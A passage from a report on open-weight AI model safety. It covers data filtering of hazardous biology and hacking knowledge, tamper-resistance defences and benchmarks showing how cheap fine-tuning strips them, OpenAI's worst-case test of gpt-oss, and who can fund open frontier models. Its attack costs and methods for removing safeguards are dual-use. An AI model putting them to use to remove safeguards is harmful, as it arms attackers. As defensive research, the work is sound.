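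The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous documents. They used all 24,453 documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either.

### What the attack would cost

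The rule of thumb for training compute also works for fine-tuning:

$$6 \times 6.9 \text{ billion} \times 305 \text{ million} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}$$

Training the original model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, 1,800 times as much as an attack. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $100. Their setup may have been slow, because an H200 can in theory perform just under 10¹⁵ operations per second, and at 40% of that speed the run would take about nine GPU-hours and cost less than $30.

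The same attack on a model with 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3.1 Pro, would take fifteen times as much computation, or roughly 500 GPU-hours, at a cost of $1,500. The real cost would be higher because the attacker would need enough chips to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory. It would still be very low for a criminal group with the $50,000 to $1 million in Zhang's example. A larger model might also need more or less text to relearn the subject, which an experiment at a single size can't show.

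O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training text, citing the more than $200,000 it cost to make the WMDP datasets and tests.

That price is a poor measure of what an attack would cost. According to Li and colleagues, the $200,000 paid for the expert-written questions, while the biology documents used for fine-tuning were papers from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Choosing the right papers takes some expertise, but much less than writing thousands of exam questions. Dangerous instructions would be harder to find than these fairly harmless stand-ins, and O'Brien and colleagues leave open how much that would slow an attacker.

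### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

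The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but less convincing for a strong model that can read fifty papers, reconcile their methods and suggest why an experiment failed. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were far too weak to test that case.

### Distillation and removable parameters

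Some newer methods try to match the durability of filtering without needing a perfect filter. One is to make a model unlearn the dangerous knowledge and then distil it into a new network that starts from random weights. The old weights may still contain suppressed knowledge, but they aren't copied into the new network. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues, which used models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

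Distilling a frontier model takes a lot of compute. For each token, training the new model takes about six operations per active parameter, and running the old model to produce the output takes another two. If both models are the same size and the developer uses as many tokens as in the original training, distillation takes a third more compute than that training did. Using fewer tokens would take less compute but would probably produce a weaker model.

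Another approach is to confine the dangerous knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete. Amodei may have had this in mind when he mentioned "modular training strategies". During training, text labelled as hazardous changes only a reserved part of the network, and the developer removes that part before publishing the weights. A single training run could then produce a full model for vetted customers and a reduced one for everyone else. This only works if the dangerous knowledge can be separated from the rest of what the model learns.

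O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Why hacking is harder to remove

Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters and a user sends 200. To fix the flaw, a programmer has to notice that nothing checks the length and work out which part of memory the extra characters will overwrite. An attacker starts with the same reasoning, then chooses the extra characters so that the computer runs the attacker's code. An AI developer can try to remove a model's ability to do that last step, but a model that couldn't do the earlier ones would be a poor programmer.

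Much hazardous biology, by contrast, consists of experimental findings that a model can't easily work out from general biology, such as which mutations help a particular flu virus spread between mammals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. They found that it works much less well on general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Hacking probably falls in between, since a model can learn a particular trick from a few documents but picks up the underlying skill from millions of ordinary programs.

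The overlap is a problem for both methods. A keyword filter can catch "pathogen", but a program with a security flaw may contain no suspicious words. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing activations regardless of which features they carry, and proposes a more selective version for overlapping knowledge.

Hacking skill is probably also easier to put back into a model than biological knowledge. An attacker can collect old software with known flaws and reward the model each time it breaks in, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The equivalent check in biology would take a laboratory and weeks of work. A shortage of training text might therefore slow down a biological attacker much more than a hacker.

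### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's figures allow a comparison at a much larger scale, but for hacking rather than biology. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further, although the company had not set out to teach hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its mid-training data (the selected text a model sees late in its general training) and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

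The company's in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run its own code on the target. The filtered model solved 81% of the tasks and the unfiltered version 90.5%. Even filtered, K3.1 Pro was substantially stronger at such tasks than Kimi K3, according to Maier.

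An attacker could probably make up the difference by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the filtered model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the unfiltered one on about 54%. With five attempts, the filtered model would then solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.43)^5 \approx 94\%$$

of the tasks, more than the unfiltered model solved with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty and some may be out of the model's reach, so extra attempts would help less than this. Even so, the filtering looks like a modest obstacle.

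O'Brien and colleagues also filtered the data from the beginning, while Moonshot AI started from the finished Kimi K3, so the new model has probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The published comparison measures the model as released and doesn't show how much fine-tuning would restore the missing ability.

Outsiders can now test the published weights, but to check the 9.5-point reduction they would also need the unfiltered version and Moonshot's test. The company says it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reports. According to Maier, Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As closed models get better at hacking, Moonshot could publish increasingly dangerous weights and still meet this standard.

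### What Tencent has said about Hy4

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the model's security training to defensive uses, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. It left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. The Straits Times adds that Tencent filtered out material on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code.

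There is less evidence for Hy4 than for K3.1 Pro. Tencent said its own specialists found no sign that the model posed higher risks of helping users break into software. It also said Hy4 couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The news reports give no baseline for "higher", no scores for either claim, and no comparison with an unfiltered version. At the launch, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards, which describe a model's testing, "in the coming days".

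Both companies announced their reductions after Beijing proposed an export ban on offensive AI tools. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method could eliminate a model's risk. The South China Morning Post, as cited by Infobae, questioned whether the solution can last, since anyone with enough equipment can modify an open model.

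Tencent's line between attack and defence is also hard to draw. Finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it, so Hy4's defensive training may help attackers too. And defenders use reverse engineering to understand malware and penetration testing to find weaknesses in their own networks. Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that removing security knowledge could hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggested giving approved professionals an unrestricted model through a controlled service. Those professionals would then depend on a provider again, which Hugging Face's investigators avoided by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

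## Whether published weights can be made to resist tampering

Filtering and unlearning are meant to remove a dangerous ability from a model. A developer can also leave the ability in and try to make the model's safeguards very hard to undo. Researchers have proposed more than a dozen methods for this since 2022. Outside teams have used cheap fine-tuning to break nearly all the methods they tested, and the few that partly held made the models much less useful.

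### How much it should cost to undo a safeguard

No safeguard can stop an attacker who has the money and skill to train an equally capable model from scratch. A realistic goal is that undoing the safeguards should cost nearly as much as building the dangerous ability anew:

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{cost of undoing the safeguards}}{\text{cost of building the ability anew}}$$

Published weights save an attacker almost nothing if removing the safeguards takes nearly as much compute as training a comparable model from scratch, but they save almost all of that compute if removal takes only a millionth as much. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same reasoning to exclude attackers willing to spend a large share of the original training compute, since they "could train their own model without safeguards".

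Removing the protection has to be hard even for the best-equipped attacker, because less skilled attackers can download a copy from which it has already been removed. Tamper resistance also matters only if no comparable open model is already available without it. It is therefore most valuable in a model that is more capable than every other open model, which attackers also have the most reason to work on.

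### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, rehearses attacks before the model is released. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and first suppressed its hazardous knowledge with a simpler unlearning method. They then ran 750 rounds of further training. In each round, an inner loop fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. An outer loop checks how much hazardous knowledge has come back and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The full objective is:

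$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}} \big[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta)) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the weights the developer will publish, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. 𝔼 is an average over simulated attacks, and the tamper-resistance loss, 𝓛_TR, is high when an attack succeeds. The two λs set how much tamper resistance and ordinary performance count in training.

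The retention term keeps the model useful:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \left\| h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \right\|^2 \right]$$

𝓛_LM measures how badly the model predicts the next word in ordinary text x. The rest measures how far the model's activations, h, have moved from their values before this training began.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered a lot. Rewarding the model when the attacked copy made large prediction errors on hazardous text worked less well, because the model learned to make the errors jump during the attacker's first few steps and then fall again. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread probability evenly over the possible next words. The simulated attack then failed throughout.

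TAR was tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The tests used the hazardous-knowledge questions from Li and colleagues, on which random guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU before attack | RMU after attack | TAR before attack | TAR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
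| Hacking | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU, the unlearning method, lost most of its effect, while TAR kept the scores close to guessing. But TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, from about 68% to 57%, and it was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

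These results did not hold up well. Qi and colleagues later repeated the tests with small changes, such as a different random seed or different training data, and overturned some of the original conclusions about TAR. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps of ordinary fine-tuning it took to raise a protected model's score on hazardous biology above 60%. In four of the five settings tested, TAR lasted between 66 and 126 steps. An unprotected model of the same kind lasted 10 to 30, so TAR added perhaps a hundred steps.

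### Self-destructing models and spectral deformation

The idea of rehearsing attacks goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to raise the compute, data and talent needed to adapt a public model to a harmful task, as a supplement to access controls. Its method mainly obstructed harmful learning, while some later ones are designed to damage the model's general abilities when someone trains it for harm. SEAM trains a model so that weight changes that would improve its harmful answers make its ordinary answers worse. CTRAP simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. If such a defence works, the attacker ends up with a model that no longer refuses but can't give useful help. It might also ruin the model for a legitimate user, such as a security company whose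 training data resembles an attacker's.

Rosati and colleagues developed spectral deformation, a defence that makes all further training go wrong. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the largest step that works reliably is roughly 1/L, where L measures how sharply the model's error curves as the weights change. The defence multiplies some of the model's internal values by a factor of thousands or more and cancels the effect elsewhere, so the outputs barely change but L becomes enormous. Training steps of normal size then wreck the model, and steps small enough to be safe have no effect. With a large enough factor, attempts to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b collapsed within about ten steps, while benchmark scores without an attack changed by at most a point. But the defence also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to want open weights.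 Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, along with other defences that slow training, using extra computation that grows only in proportion to the model's size. When they did this to their most heavily protected test model, each training step took less than three times as long. They therefore recommend such defences against accidents and unskilled attackers, but don't expect them to stop a well-funded attacker.

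### What held in TamperBench

Each of these defences was tested against its own attacks and with its own measure of success, which made them hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attempts to remove the safeguards.

An automated search tried 40 configurations for each kind of tampering on each model. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result from the configurations that didn't lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, by more than 10%. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with every request and still be useless to an attacker. The researchers scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

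All 21 models failed badly against at least one kind of tampering, with worst-case scores above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened. TAR, the best of the five, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Another defence, CRL, kept the model's abilities and reduced the damage done by harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. It made no difference against malicious tampering, where the average score was 0.85 with or without it.

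Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models:

- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, about what random guessing would score. Even so, malicious tampering still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD ended within 0.04 of the undefended scores on two of the models.
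- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences worked against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for one model, it reduced the harmfulness score after a short attack with little harmful data from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was still 0.82 or more with every tuned defence. Such defences could help a developer who worries about customers removing safeguards by accident, but they would do little to stop someone removing them on purpose.

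The main tests covered models with at most 8 billion parameters. In a smaller trial, Hossain and colleagues tampered with undefended models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, which became at least as harmful as the small ones in nearly every comparison. This is some evidence that size alone gives no protection. TamperBench also focuses on refusals, so its results are little evidence about data filtering. And a convincing written answer does not prove that the instructions would work.

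Developers of defences against tampering have often reported that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited by Hossain and colleagues. When other researchers tested such defences, the best lasted several hundred steps.

### Why defences erode when training continues

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, have a good explanation for why such different methods fail in the same way. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each one protects the model only against a limited version of the attacker. One group trains the model to stay safe under any change to its weights or activations up to a fixed size. In simplified form:

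$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

The loss 𝓛_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well, and Δ is the set of changes δ to the weights θ that the developer prepares for. Fine-tuning also changes θ. After a few steps that change may still be in Δ, but the attacker can keep training until it is outside.

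The other groups have similar limits. TAR trains the model against simulated attacks of 64 steps, but an attacker can take thousands. RepNoise scrambles the activations that harmful text produces in the released model, but further training can create new ones. Self-destructing models rely on a link the developer trained between harmful and ordinary behaviour, and an attacker may be able to train it out. Simulating longer attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model.

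To test this explanation, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In 72 runs, they fine-tuned each protected model on the same harmful examples for three full passes at each of three training speeds, measuring harmfulness and general ability along the way.

In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses, but the smallest was 0.022, which hardly matters. The results for Llama-3.1 are stronger evidence against the defences. At the highest training speed, the six protected versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, almost the same as the unprotected version at 0.528.

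Other runs at the same speed were more varied:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

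Vaccine on Llama-2 is the worst outcome for a defender, because the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. VAA on Qwen3 is closer to a success, because although the attacked model was moderately harmful, its general ability had fallen to about the level of random guessing. Only VAA on Zephyr clearly withstood the attack, but the defence had already lowered the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. Few customers would want that model, and a longer attack might still have broken the defence.

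Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once, and tested six defences, none of them from the group that scrambles activations. They also used a fixed set of examples and did not try to exploit the weaknesses of particular defences, so a real attacker could probably do better. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to resist fine-tuning have also failed against other methods.

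### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can avoid relying on tamper resistance by assuming that every safeguard will fail and assessing how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach OpenAI's High capability level in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

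*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers played this role using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed the model's refusals almost completely without hurting its general ability, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

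They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

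The comparison with open models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, and on the SecureBio tests it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. But on most tests, another open model already did about as well as the released version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

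One result suggests that weak data filtering may do little to limit a model's ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but did not do this for its closed model o4-mini. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as they would have expected without the reduction.

The logic of the test can be written as:

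$$\max_{\text{attacks within budget}} \text{capability}(\text{attack}(\theta)) < \text{danger threshold}$$

If this holds, the model stays below the threshold even when an attacker removes every safeguard, so it doesn't matter how easily they can be removed. OpenAI could only estimate the left-hand side by trying hard, and someone else might find a better method. This risk grows over time, because attackers in 2027 will be able to use newer techniques on the weights from August 2025. But a leading developer with a large budget is a reasonable stand-in for a strong attacker, and OpenAI's attempt was much better evidence than a test of the released model's refusals.

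The test can justify a release only if the model stays below the threshold. If the model ends up above it, the developer knows the weights are dangerous without their safeguards, and publication depends on how hard those safeguards are to undo. Some open models may already be above the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is probably about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, could fail a test like OpenAI's on hacking even if it passed on biology.

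Models near a capability threshold are also harder to clear for release. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Anthropic could still release Opus 4.6 and monitor its use, which the developer of an open model can't do.

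### The evidence needed above a threshold

A developer would need to show that the resistance ratio is close to 1 to justify publishing a model above a threshold. The most convincing evidence would come from outside teams who had the actual model, knew exactly how its defence worked and could use any method they liked. They would keep attacking until they had spent a substantial share of what it would cost to build the ability from scratch. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout such an attack, and running the same attack on an unprotected copy for comparison. The defence would have to keep harmfulness low throughout and leave the model good enough that people still wanted it.

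Such a test would be expensive. An attack on Llama 3.1 405B with a tenth of the model's estimated training budget would cost about $17 million. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget in the single-digit millions of dollars, and most academic tests cost far less. The largest model that Rosati and colleagues protected had about 20 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

Current results are several orders of magnitude short of the goal. The attacks that weakened the defences on Llama-3.1 made three passes over 9,000 examples. Even at a generous 500 tokens per example, that is 13.5 million tokens, less than a millionth of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta trained the model. Teaching a model only the dangerous ability might take much less compute than training a whole model, but even if it took just a thousandth as much, undoing the safeguards would take less than a thousandth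 of that.

Data filtering has come closer to making weights resist tampering. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood an attack that used about 1/1,800 of their training compute. But in their most effective setting, Rosati and colleagues got one of those models above 60% on hazardous biology questions in about 126 steps. Known flaws in the original multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, even 1/1,800 may overstate how much tampering these models can withstand.

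## Who could pay for a near-frontier open model, and why they might not publish it

A final training run on the scale of China's largest would cost roughly $30 million to $40 million at ordinary rental prices for chips. Many companies could pay that, but far fewer can also pay for the research that leads up to such a run and still afford to give the model away.

### The cost of the final training run

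The rental cost of a run depends on the amount of computation, the speed of the chips and their hourly price:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{training FLOP}}{\text{useful FLOP per chip per second} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. The table assumes H100s rent for $2 to $3 an hour each. The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate for the largest Chinese models, as cited in ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The second row assumes a run 25 times as large, closer to what the leading closed developers can afford.

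| Training compute | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 14 million | $28 million to $42 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 350 million | $0.7 billion to $1 billion |

By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $50 million to $75 million, but Scott Logic gives an outside estimate of about $170 million. The figures in the table could therefore be too low by a factor of two or three.

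They also cover only one successful run. They leave out the experiments that led to the design, failed runs, data, salaries and safety tests, and probably most of the reinforcement learning, which can be a large part of the cost. For example, Beam, the first open-weight model from the American startup Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), its reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or $21 million at $3 an hour, and a GB300 probably costs more than that per hour. If Beam was first trained on 20 trillion tokens of text (an assumed figure), that stage would have cost only $4 million to $6 million.

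Reflection's contracts give a better idea of what it costs to stay in the business. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month through 2029 for access to a data centre. The lower estimate in the table would cover about a week of those payments.

### Sponsors that earn their money elsewhere

Nvidia has the clearest reason to give a model away, because running it takes chips that Nvidia sells. *英伟达开源战略升级*, a commentary by 鲍 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, puts the company's spending on its next open model, Nemotron 4, in the billions of dollars. Three direct customers supplied 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, and big buyers such as Amazon and Google are making their own chips. If thousands of businesses ran their own models, Nvidia would depend less on its largest customers. But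 people can also run published weights on competitors' chips, which limits Nvidia's incentive to release them.

BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia wants the Nemotron 4 family to challenge the best open models. In August the main training run had not begun. Nvidia announced on 1 December that the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* says a larger Ultra version should follow. Nvidia promises "frontier accuracy", but nobody outside the project can check that yet.

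Meta also has the money, and it earns most of its revenue from advertising rather than from selling access to models. It still stopped publishing its best models. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reports that Meta returned to closed models after it reorganised its AI work under Meta Superintelligence Labs. Muse Spark, the new lab's flagship, was closed. Meta distilled its small open model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, from Muse Spark 1.2. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* adds that Meta promised to publish the weights of Spark 1.2 itself within weeks.

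Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open its weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta may be settling on a policy of publishing each version once it has a better one to sell. If new versions keep coming every few months, the older ones could still be near the frontier when Meta publishes them. But this would be a much weaker commitment than Meta made with Llama, and the company could drop it whenever an older model was still earning money.

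OpenAI could easily pay for a near-frontier open model too. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* gives distribution and politics as the reasons for an American laboratory to publish one, since open weights attract developers and the current administration has praised them. The same article places OpenAI's gpt-oss models a tier below the frontier. OpenAI has a reason to keep its free models there, because stronger ones would compete with the closed models it sells.

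### Developers that live off open models

Reflection AI has no closed flagship model to protect. Its chief executive argues that customers can own their AI only if the model is open (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). The company published the weights of its model Beam on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*).

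Reflection's finances look fragile. It raised $2 billion in 2025, and Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* mentions talks to raise another $2.5 billion. The SpaceXAI contract alone would cost about $6.3 billion if it runs its full 42 months. A second contract, with the cloud company Nebius, is worth more than $1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). Reflection will need a great deal of revenue or several more rounds of investment.

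Beam isn't yet the best open model either. It scored 80.1 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 90.6 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A richer owner could solve Reflection's money problem. The forecasting company FutureSearch cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia was discussing a larger investment in Reflection or a purchase of the company. Reflection's releases would then depend on how long Nvidia thought they helped sell chips.

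Mistral can probably afford models of the size it makes now. The original training of Large 4, which has 52 billion active parameters, would have cost about $9 million to $13 million if it used 20 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost 80 times as much. Mistral would probably need a wealthy partner for that, and it already belongs to the Nemotron Coalition, the group of companies that helps Nvidia build its open models.

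The Chinese developers have much more money than they did a year ago, but chips limit them more than money does. The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI* reports that DeepSeek was close to raising at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) and that investors valued Moonshot at $50 billion. In principle, DeepSeek's new money would pay for a dozen training runs at the upper cost estimate. As of 20 October, however, no released Chinese model was estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to ChinaTalk, which describes China as short of computing power compared with the United States.

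### Public and shared projects

A government or a group of institutions could publish a model without needing to earn the money back. The best recent university example is *K2-V2* (2025), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its developers call it the strongest fully open model, meaning they also share how they made it, and they report that it approaches the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. But Alibaba had released Qwen3-235B more than seven months earlier, and it was not at the frontier even then.

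Public budgets could roughly cover the lower estimate. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million over five years for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. That is about $30 million a year, enough for one run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each year if the institute spent nothing on staff or experiments. OpenEuroLLM, a European project that also began in 2025, has a total budget of €37.4 million. Neither budget comes close to covering a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten governments could pay for one with $100 million each, a small sum for a rich country, but they would have to agree on who controls the model and whether it is safe to publish.

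Members of the Nemotron Coalition mainly share work rather than money. They include Mistral, Perplexity and the Korean internet company NAVER, and Nvidia says they contribute data, expertise and knowledge of particular industries. Nvidia seems likely to pay for most of the computing. If it stopped, the other members would have to find another sponsor.

Institutions with less money can start from weights that someone else has published. Schwarz, who led a research project at the information company Thomson Reuters, and his colleagues argue that many institutions could reach frontier performance through continual learning, which means training an existing open model further. This is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. But it would do little to extend the period in which frontier models can be released with open weights, because it depends on another developer continuing to publish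 strong models.

### Why a developer might stop publishing

The most obvious reason not to publish is lost revenue. Suppose a developer earns a margin of $1 per million tokens sold. It has to sell 40 trillion tokens to recover the cost of a $40 million training run, and 1,000 trillion for a $1 billion run. If it publishes the weights, competition from hosting companies, which have no training costs to recover, pushes that margin down. Licence fees from large hosts replace only part of the lost revenue, because customers who run the model themselves pay nothing.

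A new company may still gain by publishing its model. ChinaTalk describes how Chinese developers gave up revenue by being open but won trust, recognition and users around the world. These gains matter most to a company that few customers know. Once it has customers, it benefits less from releasing another flagship model for free and gives up more revenue, so developers have more reason to close their models as they catch up with the frontier.

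Investors could add to the pressure not to publish. DeepSeek and Moonshot both plan to list their shares in 2027, and shareholders will probably ask how a free model pays for the next one. But a company that raises billions from a share sale could also afford to give more away for a while. Neither company has listed yet, so it is too early to tell.

Liability is harder to assess. A licence can limit what the developer owes to people who accept it, but the victim of a cyberattack that used the model has not accepted it. The developer could also face claims over copies it can't withdraw. How courts would divide the blame between the developer and the attacker is uncertain, and that uncertainty alone could make a large company cautious. Meta plans to let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for its releases, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO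 Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Because they would be accountable for the criteria, the directors may insist on stricter ones than the engineers would.

### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba makes the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, so its decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is the clearest sign that a major open developer may be changing course. The company launched the model on 16 November 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and is available only through Alibaba's services, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

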